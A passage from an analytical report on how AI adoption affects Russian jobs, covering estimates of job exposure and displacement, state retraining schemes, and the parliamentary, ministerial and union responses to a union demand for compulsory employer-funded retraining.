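A collective agreement can go further. Article 41 lists retraining among the subjects it may cover, along with employment and the terms on which workers lose their jobs. The invoice company and its union could agree, for instance, that nobody has to use a new system before completing a paid course on it. Such a clause would bind the company, although the fine for breaking a collective agreement is only 3,000 to 5,000 roubles. Filyushchenko found that collective agreements seldom contain training commitments, that unions are too weak to press for them, and that small and medium-sized firms usually have no agreement at all.

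### State-funded training

The state employment service, which operates under the 2023 Employment Law, offers free courses to people who lose their jobs. It provides them through a national project called *Kadry* ("Personnel"), and applicants can find them on the state job portal, Rabota Rossii.

In the first half of 2026, 72,700 people used the scheme, according to figures from the labour minister, Anton Kotyakov (Век, *Почти 73 тысячи россиян сменили профессию бесплатно за полгода*, 2026). They could choose from more than 4,100 programmes in 213 occupations. The most popular programme trained specialists in working with AI systems. Almost 3,900 people took it, or about one participant in twenty (Ковалева, *Почти 73 тысячи россиян прошли бесплатное переобучение за полгода*, 2026).

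Life.ru's *Спрос на переобучение по нацпроекту «Кадры» вырос в 4,5 раза* (2026) gave a later but lower count of 64,500 people who had completed programmes between January and mid-September. The minister's figure probably includes people who were still studying. Life.ru's count was 4.5 times the total for the same period of 2025, which implies about 14,000 people then.

Eligibility depends mainly on personal circumstances. In the Amur region in the Far East, the scheme covers the unemployed, people under 35 or over 50, women with children under seven, disabled people and veterans of the war in Ukraine, according to Амурская правда's *Полтысячи амурчан прошли бесплатное переобучение по нацпроекту «Кадры»* (2026). The newspaper does not list employees at risk of losing their jobs. By this list, a 30-year-old clerk who has received a redundancy notice could apply because of her age, but her 42-year-old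 colleague with teenage children would have to wait until she was unemployed. The full federal rules may be more generous than the newspaper's summary. The government has helped people before dismissal before, when it paid in 2022 to train industrial workers at risk of losing their jobs.

Eligible people do not automatically get a place. By the start of July, the Amur region had received 1,148 applications and approved 709. Its most popular courses included neural networks, business software, welding, bulldozer driving, drone operation and junior nursing. Such courses can prepare a clerk for another occupation, but they are less useful to someone who is staying in her job and needs to learn the system her employer has bought.

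The scheme is also small for a country with more than 70 million workers. In its article on Chernogaev's demand, Российская газета cites a forecast that employers expect 59 per cent of staff to need further training or retraining by 2030. If even a fraction of that share need it in Russia, employers will have to provide most of the training.

### What the October demand would add

Article 196 makes training compulsory for particular kinds of work, but a company that introduces AI may otherwise decide for itself whether its staff need training. Chernogaev's demand would extend the compulsory training to workers in any occupation when their employer introduces robots, AI or new equipment.

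Under the existing Article 187, clerks whom the company sent on a course away from work would keep their posts and average pay. The company would presumably pay for the course, as other employers do when training is compulsory. If Filyushchenko's reasoning about medical staff applies, the company also could not make the clerks promise to stay afterwards. Employers would probably object most to this restriction, since a clerk who has learned a widely used AI system at one company's expense becomes more attractive to its competitors.

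His call to put training into collective agreements would add nothing to the law, because Article 41 already allows it. The demand as he worded it would also give nothing to the 25 clerks who lose their jobs, and they would still depend on the employment service.

Even the clerks who stay could find the new right hard to use. If the company ignored its duty, they could complain to the labour inspectorate, but under the Supreme Court's ruling in the electromechanic's case they could not arrange the course themselves and recover the cost. For clerks to enforce the right on their own, parliament would also have to change that rule or provide another remedy.

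## How many jobs is AI replacing in Russia?

Nobody has a reliable count of the jobs AI is replacing in Russia. Officials, economists and union leaders quote very different percentages, mostly because they count different things. Nearly all the figures describe what AI could do, which doesn't reliably show what employers have done with it. The closest thing to a measurement is a study of firms in 2022 and 2023, which found that AI reduced staff numbers in some companies and increased them in others.

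### How exposure becomes displacement

Economists treat an occupation as a set of tasks and ask how many of them AI could perform. An invoice clerk reads invoices, types them in, chases suppliers about mistakes and explains to a manager why a payment is late. If software can do the first two, the job counts as exposed, even if the clerk's employer never buys the software.

An AI system is worth buying only if it saves more than it costs, including the time people spend checking its output. If it does, the employer has spare staff hours and can take on more work, reduce overtime, leave posts empty when people retire, stop recruiting or dismiss staff. A recruitment freeze is harder to notice than a dismissal because it harms people who never worked there and who may never learn why the job was not advertised.

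AI can displace people by doing only part of a job. In the earlier example, a company with 40 invoice clerks installed software that took over roughly five-eighths of the work. The company kept 15 clerks, and the other 25 lost their posts. If cheaper processing had brought in two and a half times as many invoices, the company would have needed nearly all 40. So neither the share of fully automatable jobs nor the level of exposure is enough to predict how many people will lose their jobs.

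### How exposed Russian jobs are

The Russian estimate with the clearest method comes from Rostislav Kapelyushnikov, a labour economist at the Higher School of Economics (HSE) in Moscow. In *Риски внедрения искусственного интеллекта для занятости в России* (Risks of AI adoption for employment in Russia, 2026), he applied scores made for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, to Russian employment data.

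The ILO's researchers started from a Polish classification of about 2,500 occupations and 30,000 tasks. They asked more than 1,600 workers how far AI could do their tasks, asked experts the same questions, and used the AI models GPT-4o and Gemini to reconcile the answers. They then scored each occupation from 0 (only a person can do the work) to 1 (AI can do it unaided) and sorted the occupations into six grades of exposure. Kapelyushnikov matched the scores to the occupations in the 2019 labour force survey by Rosstat, the state statistics agency.

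The average Russian job scored 0.30, so AI could do roughly a third of its tasks. Kapelyushnikov put 0.8 per cent of jobs in the top grade of exposure and 12 per cent in the top two grades combined, which he calls high exposure. He counts 31.3 per cent as significantly exposed, a figure that also includes the next two grades, "moderate" and "low". About half of all jobs had no exposure.

| Group | High exposure, % of jobs | Significant exposure, % of jobs |
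|---|---|---|
| All workers | 12.0 | 31.3 |
| Women | 16.8 | 41.5 |
| Men | 7.4 | 21.7 |
| Office clerks | 74.6 | 93.8 |
| Senior professionals | 32.4 | 40.0 |
| Mid-level specialists | 12.6 | 42.0 |
| Managers | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| Sales and service staff | 0.1 | 47.1 |
| Machine operators, assemblers and drivers | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| Skilled manual workers | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Finance and insurance (all staff) | 69.7 | 85.3 |
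| Information and communications (all staff) | 48.9 | 71.1 |

Kapelyushnikov expects office clerks to be the main target and is reassured that they made up under 3 per cent of workers in 2019. But his figures imply that about two-thirds of the highly exposed jobs belong to senior professionals, who made up a quarter of the workforce. Nine in ten IT professionals and three-quarters of business and administration professionals are in the top two grades of exposure. These are large groups, and some are expensive to employ. Median pay in finance and insurance was 111,200 roubles a month in July 2026, against 52,100 in education, according to bank data that Российская газета published with its report on the Sochi forum. An employer therefore has more to gain from automating a job in finance or insurance than one in education.

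Workers in their twenties are more exposed to AI than older ones, and graduates far more than people who left school early. But sex, age and education made very little difference once Kapelyushnikov held occupation and industry constant. He concludes that any state support should go to a narrow set of occupations rather than to demographic groups. The free state courses described earlier mostly select people by demographic group, using criteria such as age and having young children.

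His data are from 2019, because Rosstat has not given independent researchers detailed occupational data since the early 2020s. He estimates that changes in the mix of occupations had raised the average score to 0.34 by 2025. Recalculating it from the broad occupational shares he publishes gives only a little over 0.30, so the age of the data probably matters less than he suggests. Another weakness is that the scores assume Russian accountants, for example, do the same tasks as Polish ones.

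A bigger problem is that the scores cover generative AI, which produces text, code and images, as people judged it in 2025. They largely leave out robots and machine vision, which is why skilled manual workers appear almost unaffected, though Chernogaev's demand also covers robots and new equipment. AI has also improved quickly since GPT-4o, so the scores for office and professional work are probably already too low. Kapelyushnikov accepts that further progress could make the consequences "much more dramatic", but thinks this can't be measured.

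He also says his figures are an upper limit for present technology, since cost, poor infrastructure and regulation will slow its spread, and he calls fears of very high unemployment unfounded alarmism. His evidence supports only the narrower claim that few occupations will disappear, and does not show how many workers employers would still need in them. Results also vary widely with the method used, and the estimates he reviews for the United States range from about 20 per cent of work exposed to more than 60 per cent.

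### The global figures in the October article

In October, Chernogaev used a figure from the same ILO study: about one worker in four worldwide is in an occupation exposed to AI, including those with low exposure. The share is 34 per cent in rich countries and 11 per cent in poor ones. The Labour Ministry also quoted the figure on 30 November, and Vedomosti accurately reported it as the share of jobs in which generative AI could change some tasks.

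The October article gave no source for its forecasts that 59 per cent of staff will need training by 2030 and that 39 per cent of key skills will change or become outdated by then. Both numbers match the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, a worldwide survey of large employers that covered skills in general, not only AI.

None of these figures is specific to Russia. They give reasonable grounds to expect that a lot of training will be needed somewhere, but a negotiator could not use them to show how many people at a Russian bank or factory need it. The article added that the figures do not mean all these people will lose their jobs.

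### The Labour Ministry's 7.5 per cent

In the most alarming official estimate, about 7.5 per cent of Russian workers could soon lose their usual jobs. The estimate comes from VNII Truda, the Labour Ministry's research institute. Its acting head, Vladimir Smirnov, presented the results in mid-May 2026 at the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament. *ИИ готовит почву для увольнений* (AI is preparing the ground for dismissals, 2026), a column by Valery Vyzhutovich, reported them in Российская газета in July.

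The institute surveyed several thousand companies that already use AI. Such companies make up about 5–6 per cent of "the economy", which presumably means of firms. The institute estimated the risk that AI would replace the people working there. This "critical risk" was 82 per cent for clerks, 64 per cent for mid-level specialists, 60 per cent for highly qualified specialists, 58 per cent for managers and 37 per cent for unskilled workers.

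The column does not explain how risks of 37 to 82 per cent become a national figure of 7.5 per cent. Weighted by the 2025 occupational shares in Kapelyushnikov's paper, the risks average about 56 per cent. If the institute assumed that only firms already using AI would replace anyone, those firms would have to employ about 13 per cent of the workforce to yield 7.5 per cent. That is possible, because firms that use AI may be larger than average, but this is only a guess at the institute's method. The column also does not define critical risk or say what period "soon" covers.

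The regional results also suggest that the figures come from a model. They range only from 7 per cent in Chechnya to 8.06 per cent in the Amur region, with Moscow at 7.87 per cent, although these places have very different economies. The institute may have applied the same national risk estimates to each region's mix of occupations.

The column describes the 7.5 per cent both as people losing their usual posts and as "potential unemployment", but a clerk who moves to customer service in the same company loses her post without becoming unemployed. The institute withheld the absolute number because it did not want to spread panic. Russia has more than 70 million workers, so 7.5 per cent is over five million people.

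The Network of BRICS Scientific Research Institutes of Labor published earlier slides for a conference in Brasília, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Labor in Russia* (2025), in which VNII Truda's Maria Sergeeva gave a different range, estimating that 9 to 23 per cent of workers were at risk of "mass and partial" displacement. The lower figure may refer to mass displacement and the higher one to partial, but the slides don't make this clear.

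In June 2026 Deputy Prime Minister Tatyana Golikova gave a third estimate, saying that the economy could need 10 per cent fewer workers if 30 per cent of the potential of AI and other new technology were realised, Ferra.ru reported. The Labour Ministry and Sberbank, the country's largest bank, based this preliminary estimate on foreign studies and data on 900 occupational groups. Sberbank also develops and sells AI, so it has an interest in a high estimate of what AI can do. A lower need for workers could mean dismissals, unfilled posts or a smaller labour shortage.

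Days later, the labour minister, Anton Kotyakov, said that AI's effect on the labour market was limited and that he did not expect a sharp rise in unemployment in the long run, according to Lenta.ru. Both statements can be true if AI mainly fills gaps in the workforce, but neither describes what has already happened to people's jobs.

### How many firms use AI

VNII Truda's 5–6 per cent is low compared with other figures. HSE's *Artificial Intelligence Transforms Employment in Russian Companies*, an article on research by the economist Larisa Smirnykh, reports that nearly a third of Russian companies said they used AI in 2023. According to the slides from Brasília, about half of the organisations in the industries surveyed used at least one AI technology. Adoption cannot have fallen from a half to a twentieth in six months, so the surveys must have used different samples and definitions of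 AI. For example, a firm with one chatbot on its website may count as an AI user in one survey and not in another.

The share of a firm's workers who use AI is a more useful measure. According to the slides, 5 per cent of workers or fewer used it in 62 per cent of organisations, and more than 10 per cent used it in only 23 per cent. A company can therefore truthfully report that it has adopted AI when nearly all its staff work as they did before.

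Nina Kuzmina, the federation's deputy chair, said at the State Duma round table on 30 November that 51 per cent of Russian companies see no need for AI, 30 per cent find it too expensive and 14 per cent lack the specialists to use it. She added that some prefer to give the work to a person because AI's output takes too long to check (Lenta.ru).

The 51 per cent may partly reflect unfamiliarity with AI. In a 2024 survey on the state job portal, which the slides also cite, a third of the employers not using generative AI had never come across it, and another 17 per cent did not know where they could apply it. Only 8 per cent knew the technology and saw no economic sense in using it. Employers who have not looked at AI could change their minds within a year, so low adoption today is weak evidence of low adoption in 2028.

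### Why the headlines said unions saw no threat

According to Kuzmina, AI could fully replace about 1 per cent of Russian jobs, and partial automation could affect about 30 per cent of workers. Lenta.ru reported this under a headline about Russian unions seeing no threat to jobs from AI. The next day, Vedomosti repeated the 30 per cent figure in a story from the Duma, under a headline about citizens' worries over AI job cuts.

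Lenta.ru's account gives no source for Kuzmina's numbers, but they closely match Kapelyushnikov's 0.8 and 31.3 per cent. Vedomosti had covered his findings in August, reporting that almost a third of jobs faced some influence from AI and that the threat of full automation was negligible. If he is the source, Kuzmina made a technical score sound more definite than it is. No occupation in his data scores much above 0.7, so even the jobs in the top grade include work that AI cannot do. Employers can also cut many posts in an occupation that AI only partly automates, as the invoice clerks show.

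The headline also left out much of what she said. She said office staff, beginners, women in administrative roles and people working in communications were at risk, and that young specialists would be hit hardest. In May another federation representative, Elena Kosakovskaya, had responded to the 7.5 per cent estimate by saying that everyone faces the threat of losing their job, according to Vyzhutovich's column. The federation does not seem to have an agreed assessment.

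Kuzmina's figures fit the October demand fairly well. If AI removes few jobs and changes many, most of the people affected will stay with their employer and need training on a new system, which is what Chernogaev asked for. A forecast of mass dismissals would have better supported a demand for higher severance pay or a longer notice period. But the figures also make the demand less urgent, because an employer can reply that a problem affecting 1 per cent of jobs does not need a new legal duty.

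They fit less well for young people. Kuzmina said that entry-level vacancies had fallen by 29 per cent worldwide, but Lenta.ru's report gives no source or period for the figure. It is not specific to Russia, and vacancies can fall for many reasons, including weak growth and high interest rates. But if she is right that beginners suffer most, a right to retraining at work would not help those who have never been hired, because they have no employer to demand training from.

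### Evidence of actual job losses

Smirnykh's research comes closest to measuring displacement. *Искусственный интеллект на предприятиях России* (2025) uses a nationally representative survey of firms for 2022 and 2023 to estimate how AI changed the number of people they employed. Growing companies may be more likely to buy AI, so a simple comparison of firms with and without it could make growth that was already under way look like an effect of AI. Her statistical method is meant to correct for this.

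She found that AI reduced staff numbers in small and large firms and increased them in medium-sized ones. This is evidence that AI has cut employment in some Russian companies, though they may have left posts empty rather than dismissed people. Most of the period she studied was before generative AI became common in offices, so the effect on clerks and programmers today could be quite different.

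Other research looks at risk rather than jobs already lost. *The impact of artificial intelligence and automation on indicators*, by the Gaidar Institute, an economic research body in Moscow, identified about 50 occupations under pressure from both older automation and AI. They include translators, journalists, designers, marketers and application programmers, and the institute presents the danger to them as a loss of income. The Presidential Academy, a state university in Moscow, expects the loss of tasks to be large in some industries and slight in others, according to a study Lenta.ru reported on in October.

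Competition for jobs is fierce in some of the exposed occupations. According to Vyzhutovich, employers receive 27.2 résumés for each vacancy in marketing, advertising and public relations, and 20.7 in IT. The online school Zerocoder University compared the number of résumés per vacancy in 23 occupations with their risk of automation and found that competition was stronger where the risk was higher. BB.LV's *They Can't Find a Place* (2026) based its headline that AI would take more than a million jobs from Russians in 2026 on this comparison.

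The study's correlation across 23 occupations does not show how many people lost work, or why. Companies also postpone marketing and IT projects when credit is expensive, so the same pattern could appear without AI. The ratios cover applicants at every level, so they do not show whether beginners are doing worse than experienced staff.

Companies are not a reliable source either. Vyzhutovich writes that Sberbank, the telecoms company Rostelecom and the cloud provider MWS say they use AI to raise productivity, not to save on staff, and that surveys of Russian companies find no plans for mass dismissals because of AI. Companies have good reason to say this to their staff and to the government. Others may have a motive to overstate AI's role, since blaming AI for job cuts sounds better to investors than admitting poor sales.

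A single documented case can be more informative than a count of redundancies. The dispute between Rozhnova and the company Alisa began with an offer of shorter hours to one person, which such a count would miss. Even a declared redundancy would be hard to trace to AI, because the legal ground is the same whether software replaced the worker or the factory lost its orders.

Much of the effect may also involve no dismissals. Analysts quoted in the column describe companies that want to expand without hiring many new people, and 63 per cent of employers now say their main aim is to raise productivity rather than add staff. A bank that doubles its lending with the same number of clerks has replaced jobs that would otherwise have existed, but nobody can count those jobs directly.

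### A labour shortage with job cuts ahead

The government expects Russia to have too few workers regardless of how AI affects jobs. The Labour Ministry estimates that the economy will need to attract another 3.1 million workers by 2030, and Rosstat forecasts that the population will fall by almost 7.7 million by 2046, a figure Chernogaev cited in October. According to the slides from Brasília, unemployment was minimal in November 2025 and the labour shortage had been growing since 2023, especially in manufacturing.

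Employers could also cut posts as people retire or leave for other reasons. VNII Truda forecasts in its slides that 10.1 million people will leave employment between 2025 and 2029, about two million a year. Its 7.5 per cent estimate implies a loss of about five million posts, which is less than three years of such departures, so in principle employers could absorb even that loss without dismissing anyone.

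Automation will often affect different occupations from the ones workers are leaving. A retiring welder leaves a vacancy that a redundant invoice clerk cannot fill without retraining, and may not want. Alexei Nezhivoi of the independent union New Labour told Российская газета in October that robots would probably come to services before industry, so they were unlikely to end the labour shortage in the next few years. Russia could therefore have too many marketers and too few welders at the same time, and the résumé figures suggest that this is already happening.

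Official hopes of filling worker shortages with AI look optimistic for the same reason. According to the slides, generative AI could make up for as much as 84 per cent of the shortage in health and social care and 65 per cent in manufacturing. Yet Kapelyushnikov finds high exposure to AI in only about 7 per cent of jobs in either sector, and Kuzmina named medicine and production as the areas where AI is spreading most slowly. Hospitals are short of people to examine, treat and lift patients. Software that writes up notes will save staff some time but will not do much of that work.

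Even now, the shortage is not protecting every worker. Nezhivoi said some factories have moved to a four-day week because demand for their products has fallen. In November Alexander Shokhin, head of the main employers' association, the Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs, warned that companies would be forced to cut staff in 2027. He blamed the high key interest rate and poor prospects for recovery, not AI (BFM.ru's *Глава РСПП предупредил о возможных сокращениях сотрудников в 2027 году*, 2026).

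If those cuts come, it will be even harder to tell how many jobs AI is replacing. High interest rates could slow displacement by making AI systems harder to finance, but a company that has to reduce its wage bill will start with the jobs it can most easily do without, and AI adds office jobs to that group. The cause of a dismissal would matter under a right to retraining that begins when an employer introduces new technology. An accountant dismissed in 2027 because her company could not afford its loans would have no claim to training under Chernogaev's wording, even if AI were the reason nobody hired her afterwards.

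## How have parliament, ministries, employers and other unions responded?

Russian officials agree that workers will need new skills as AI spreads, but none is reported to have taken up Chernogaev's demand that employers teach those skills. The closest proposals came from parliament in June 2026, four months before he spoke. Since October, the chair of the State Duma's labour committee has favoured advising employers, and a smaller union association has asked for more than Chernogaev did.

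### Before October: an AI law without a word on jobs

On 8 July 2026 the Duma passed Russia's first law devoted to AI, which was due to take effect in September. According to the State Duma's *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026), the law introduces a basic definition of AI and sets principles for large foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots. It also creates categories of "sovereign" and "national" models. Data for these models must be processed in Russia with the participation of Russian companies, and their developers can get state support, including access to training data. Kommersant's *В Госдуме обсудили защиту трудящихся от искусственного интеллекта* (2026) pointed out that the law does not address AI's effect on the labour market.

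Anton Nemkin, a member of the Duma's information policy committee, told Российская газета that deputies had deliberately kept sectoral detail out of the law. He argued that a framework law could adapt as the technology changed, and that Russia must not lose the global technology race. On jobs, his defence is partly fair, because the Labour Code applies to a dismissal regardless of what software led to it. But the new law did not close the gap in the code's training rules.

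The law's sponsors saw it as more than industrial policy. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko, who oversaw the bill, told the newspaper that it was also needed to protect citizens, for example from deepfakes. Roman Mezentsev, an independent IT expert, wanted the detailed rules to let people demand that a human review an AI decision, such as a bank's credit score. He was talking about bank customers, but such a right could also help workers whose employer uses software to rank them before a redundancy.

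The Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, said the government would now write the detailed regulations and that deputies must return to the law's main provisions before the end of the year. Someone could raise the issue of employment then, but a law about models and their developers would be an unusual place to impose a duty on every employer that buys software.

### The proposal to cap replacement at 10 per cent

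Kaplan Panesh, a deputy from the nationalist party LDPR and deputy chair of the Duma's budget and tax committee, made the most far-reaching proposal. Kavshar, from the same party, later stressed that AI is not a ground for dismissal, but Panesh started from the fact that employers can already dismiss people by calling it redundancy. He told Life.ru at the St Petersburg economic forum in early June that notice, offers of vacant posts and severance pay were not enough protection. He cited an unnamed American IT company that had dismissed 30,000 people in a month and replaced them with AI that those workers had trained.

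His main idea was that no organisation would be allowed to replace more than 10 per cent of its staff with AI in one year. Microenterprises, with up to 15 people, could exceed this limit if they gave extra guarantees of retraining.

The rest of the package, set out in Regions.ru's *ИИ заменяет людей на работе* (2026), is closer to what Chernogaev later asked for, and in places goes well beyond it:

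- An employer could dismiss someone because of AI only after retraining them and offering every alternative vacancy, including lower-ranking ones.
- The training would be free to the worker. The employer would pay for it directly or through social insurance, and state job centres would help with the search for work.
- If AI had taken over a post completely, the employer could cut it without meeting those conditions first, but would still owe the worker training and a new job.
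- Companies replacing more than 5 per cent of their staff in a year would appear in a public register and report how many people they had retrained and placed.
- Companies that used AI without dismissing people could pay less profit tax, for example 1–2 per cent less if they retrained at least 70 per cent of the workers they had planned to replace.

The exception for fully automated posts could weaken the whole scheme because employers would have a strong incentive to describe posts as fully automated. Someone would have to check whether those descriptions were accurate.

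The tax relief looks too small to change many decisions. Suppose the company with 40 invoice clerks from the earlier example makes a profit of 100 million roubles a year. If Panesh meant percentage points, the company would save one or two million roubles in tax by retraining 18 of the 25 clerks it had planned to replace and dismissing none, but keeping all 25 would cost 24 million a year in wages. The relief would mostly reward companies that wanted to keep their staff anyway, and a company could qualify more easily by exaggerating how many people it had planned to replace.

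### What the cap would do in a firm of 20 and a firm of 2,000

Suppose a firm of 20 people wants to cut five posts because of AI, and a firm of 2,000 wants to cut 300. Both pay salaries of 80,000 roubles a month. Each firm counts its staff on 1 January, rounds the 10 per cent down to a whole number and makes its cuts straight away. Nobody leaves for other reasons.

The small firm may cut two posts in the first year. It then has 18 people, and 10 per cent of 18 is 1.8, so it may cut only one post in each of the next three years. The large firm may cut 200 in the first year and the remaining 100 in the second.

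The table compares this delay with a duty to retrain each person before dismissal. It assumes a three-month course that costs 60,000 roubles per person and overlaps with the notice period for two months, so the firm pays one extra month's wages.

| | Firm of 20 | Firm of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the firm wants to cut | 5 | 300 |
| Posts it may cut in the first year under the cap | 2 | 200 |
| Year in which it finishes under the cap | Fourth | Second |
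| Wages for posts it has to keep meanwhile, roubles | 5.76 million | 96 million |
| The same per planned cut, roubles | 1,152,000 | 320,000 |
| Courses and extra wages under a retraining duty, roubles | 700,000 | 42 million |
| The same per planned cut, roubles | 140,000 | 140,000 |

The wages are not entirely lost, since the people in those posts can still do useful work. But the cap burdens the small firm several times more than the large one, mainly because five posts are a quarter of the small firm's staff, while 300 are only 15 per cent of the large firm's. Rounding increases the difference. After the fourth year, the small firm has 15 people and moves to the looser rules for microenterprises.

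A cap of 10 per cent of staff a year would still allow large employers to make quite large cuts. A firm of 2,000 could dismiss 200 people at once, which is already a mass dismissal under the 1993 thresholds, and do so about once a year. If the limit followed the calendar year, it could cut 200 people in December and another 180 in January. Nationally, 10 per cent of staff is more than seven million people a year, well above the 7.5 per cent of workers that the Labour Ministry's research institute considers at risk in total. The cap would therefore restrain only employers that cut an unusually large share of their staff, such as a call centre or a translation agency.

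The cap would prevent the sudden loss of a large share of the jobs in one workplace. That has some value in a town with one big employer, because 300 people probably have a better chance of finding work if they look in two batches than all at once. But the cap does nothing for the first 10 per cent to lose their jobs, or for those who stay and have to work with the new system.

A retraining duty would give each of the five people a new skill, but it sets no limit on cuts, so the firm of 20 could still dismiss them all as soon as they had finished their courses. If the duty also covered staff who stay, as Chernogaev's wording suggests, it would protect the other 15 from failing an assessment on software nobody had taught them to use. Panesh wanted both measures, which makes sense because they address different harms.

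The best objection to the cap is that an employer can avoid it by giving another reason for the job cuts. A company that installs an AI system in the spring and cuts 400 posts in the autumn can blame weak orders, and a court would seldom look into it. To apply the cap, an inspector would have to decide how many of the 400 posts AI had replaced, and whether to count posts left empty when people retired. Panesh's rule on retraining before dismissal has the same weakness, because it depends on the reason for the dismissal. A duty that begins when the employer installs the system, as in Chernogaev's version, largely avoids the problem.

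### State courses for workers near pension age

Later in June another deputy, Yaroslav Samylin, proposed that the state should do the retraining. In a letter to the labour minister, Anton Kotyakov, he asked for a programme for workers approaching pension age. When an employer automated their jobs, the programme would offer them training as operators or controllers of the new systems, without waiting for them to apply. He argued that existing training is aimed mostly at the young and that older workers lack suitable courses. He also thought that older workers' knowledge of production, combined with AI skills, could be a considerable resource for their companies (Regions.ru).

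This resembles Chernogaev's demand in that the worker stays with the employer and learns to run the technology that changed the job, but it differs in who pays. Samylin presented it as an advantage that his programme would relieve employers of the financial and organisational burden of adapting their staff.

The main argument against a public training programme is that it would pay for at least some training that many companies would have funded anyway, along with the training employers refuse to fund. A company that buys an AI system gains from having people who can operate it. The programme might be better value if it covered only transferable skills and left the company to teach its own system.

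The choice of age group is doubtful too. Kapelyushnikov found that occupation affects exposure far more than age does, so on exposure alone a 30-year-old accounts clerk has a stronger claim than a 60-year-old welder. Samylin could answer that a 30-year-old clerk who loses her job has decades to start again, whereas an employer may not seriously consider someone of 60. This is a good reason to help older people who lose their jobs, but his programme was for people whose jobs change.

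Other deputies put the responsibility on workers. On 21 October, the day before Chernogaev's statement appeared, Svetlana Bessarab said Russians must constantly improve their qualifications and learn new skills to remain in demand, according to Парламентская газета. That is sound advice for an individual, but following it requires time and money for courses and a correct guess about which system the employer will buy.

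### How ministers describe the problem

Ministers talk about AI mainly as a way to raise productivity and fill vacancies. At the St Petersburg forum, Kotyakov also used the figure of 7.5 per cent, but said he meant functions that employers could hand from workers to AI to free time for other tasks, not job cuts, as Govorit Moskva's *Антон Котяков рассказал о перспективе замены части трудовых функций ИИ* (2026) reported. The published account of his own ministry's research institute had presented the same figure as the share of people losing their usual posts.

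The two descriptions can be reconciled. If AI took over 7.5 per cent of everyone's tasks, each person with a 40-hour week would gain three hours. In an office of 40 clerks, that adds up to three full-time posts. The employer can use the time to clear a backlog or end overtime, or it can cut three posts and share out the remaining work. Kotyakov described what AI makes possible but did not mention that the employer chooses how to use the time.

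Deputy Prime Minister Tatyana Golikova also emphasised productivity. *AI and Robotics Set to Reshape Russian Labor Market* (2026), from the state news outlet Sputnik, reports that she told the forum Russia ranks 37th in the world for labour productivity despite training many specialists in vocational colleges. She said AI could affect about 40 per cent of jobs worldwide and up to 60 per cent in advanced economies, and that the result would depend on how well each country adapts. She estimated that Russia might need 10 per cent fewer workers, based on calculations that, according to Ferra.ru, also focused on productivity.

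The ministry's tone had changed little by the end of November. Deputy Labour Minister Dmitry Platygin cited the global figure of one worker in four and added that the most exposed occupations account for about 3.3 per cent of world employment. He said he was talking about automating parts of the work, not replacing people completely. The ministry also expects AI to reduce Russia's labour shortage and correct imbalances between occupations, according to Парламентская газета.

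If AI mostly fills labour shortages, the government has little reason to slow it down or make it more expensive for employers. But software that does a clerk's work eases a shortage of welders only if someone retrains the clerk. Her employer has no reason to pay to train her for a new occupation, and Chernogaev's wording does not clearly cover such training, so the small state scheme of free courses would have to provide most of it.

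President Vladimir Putin has proposed updating the national AI strategy to run until 2036 and has drawn attention to how people and autonomous systems will work together. The updated strategy might cover training, but employees could not rely on it in court because it is a planning document.

### After October: the Duma round table

Kavshar announced on 12 November that her committee would hold a round table on AI and the labour market at the end of the month. Voters had been writing to the committee to ask whether their occupations would survive and what they would earn, and she wanted companies to explain how AI was affecting their staffing tables and relations with employees. She did not present the round table as a response to the federation.

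Six days later she gave her own view, that Russians should not expect mass job cuts because of AI. She told RIA Novosti that automating some tasks creates a need for others, so people would become "even more valuable", although they would have to learn new tools (Парламентская газета). She called forecasts of vanished occupations and millions of unemployed only hypotheses. Kommersant reports that she cited an unemployment rate of about 2.2 per cent, an acute shortage of staff and the example of call centres. She said customers still want to settle a problem with a person, despite some forecasts that AI will replace call-centre operators, and that older people find bots especially awkward.

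Customers often prefer a person, but the bank decides how many operators it employs, and it may accept some customer irritation in return for a much lower wage bill. Low unemployment is better evidence, since people who lose their jobs in a tight market usually find others sooner. But the unemployment rate is an average, and the market for marketing and IT staff is already crowded.

At the round table on 30 November, Kavshar was more worried about inequality than about the number of jobs. She divided workers into those who have digital skills and can develop them on their own, and those who cannot because of age or other reasons. She said this division was already affecting pay. To prevent discrimination, she wanted to train and retrain pensioners and people approaching pension age so that they could use AI and stay competitive. She also called on all branches of government to revise the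 national strategy together and regulate the use of neural networks at work (Парламентская газета).

Kavshar's remarks partly support the federation's case, because she accepts that some people will not learn AI by themselves and that somebody has to teach them. But she named older people as the priority, as Samylin had, and in her reported remarks she did not say that the employer must provide or pay for the training.

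In comments to RIA Novosti the same day, published as *В Госдуме предложили обучать работодателей внедрению ИИ в бизнес-процессы* (2026), she proposed educating employers about AI. She said they misread statistics on its efficiency because they see successful examples without understanding what lies behind them. In her view, small and medium-sized firms wrongly believed they could shift some tasks to AI and cut staff. She said AI does not lead to mass cuts in large companies because they have good strategic planning, which smaller firms rarely do. She suggested recommendations explaining that AI cannot perform all of a worker's functions, and guidance on raising productivity without reducing staff.

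Advice could prevent some bad decisions. For example, a small firm might dismiss its bookkeeper and then find that the software mishandles a third of its invoices, which would harm both the firm and the bookkeeper. Advice also costs little, and it could reach firms without a union or collective agreement.

A leaflet will not persuade a company to keep 25 clerks if AI really can do most of their work. Kavshar's contrast between large and smaller firms also fits poorly with Smirnykh's study, in which AI reduced staff numbers in large firms too. Large companies may well plan better, but some seem to have planned to cut staff.

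Kavshar told the meeting that deputies wanted to act in advance and develop regulation, not merely measure AI's influence, Kommersant reported. This stated intention to regulate came with no duty, date or draft text. The recommendations she described had yet to be written and would be advice to employers.

### Where employers stand

Employers would bear most of the cost of a right to retraining, but their associations' position on paying for it is unclear. The Duma committee invited businesses to the round table, but the accounts in Kommersant and Parlamentskaya Gazeta quote none of them. Shokhin, the head of the main employers' association, warned of job cuts in 2027, but he was talking about interest rates, not replying to the unions.

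Employers' interests are easier to identify. In a labour shortage, a company that needs people who can work with AI has a reason to train its existing staff, and it can argue that a legal duty would only add paperwork to what it already does. It can also argue that the money spent on a course is wasted if the worker soon leaves for a competitor or a software update makes the course obsolete. Compulsory training would give companies that already find AI too expensive another reason not to buy it.

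The argument from the labour shortage is strongest in factories and hospitals, where replacements are hard to find, and much weaker in offices, where AI can do the most work. With so many applicants for IT jobs, an employer may find it cheaper to hire somebody who already knows the new system than to teach an employee of ten years. A legal right to retraining would help that employee, whom the employer has no market incentive to retrain.

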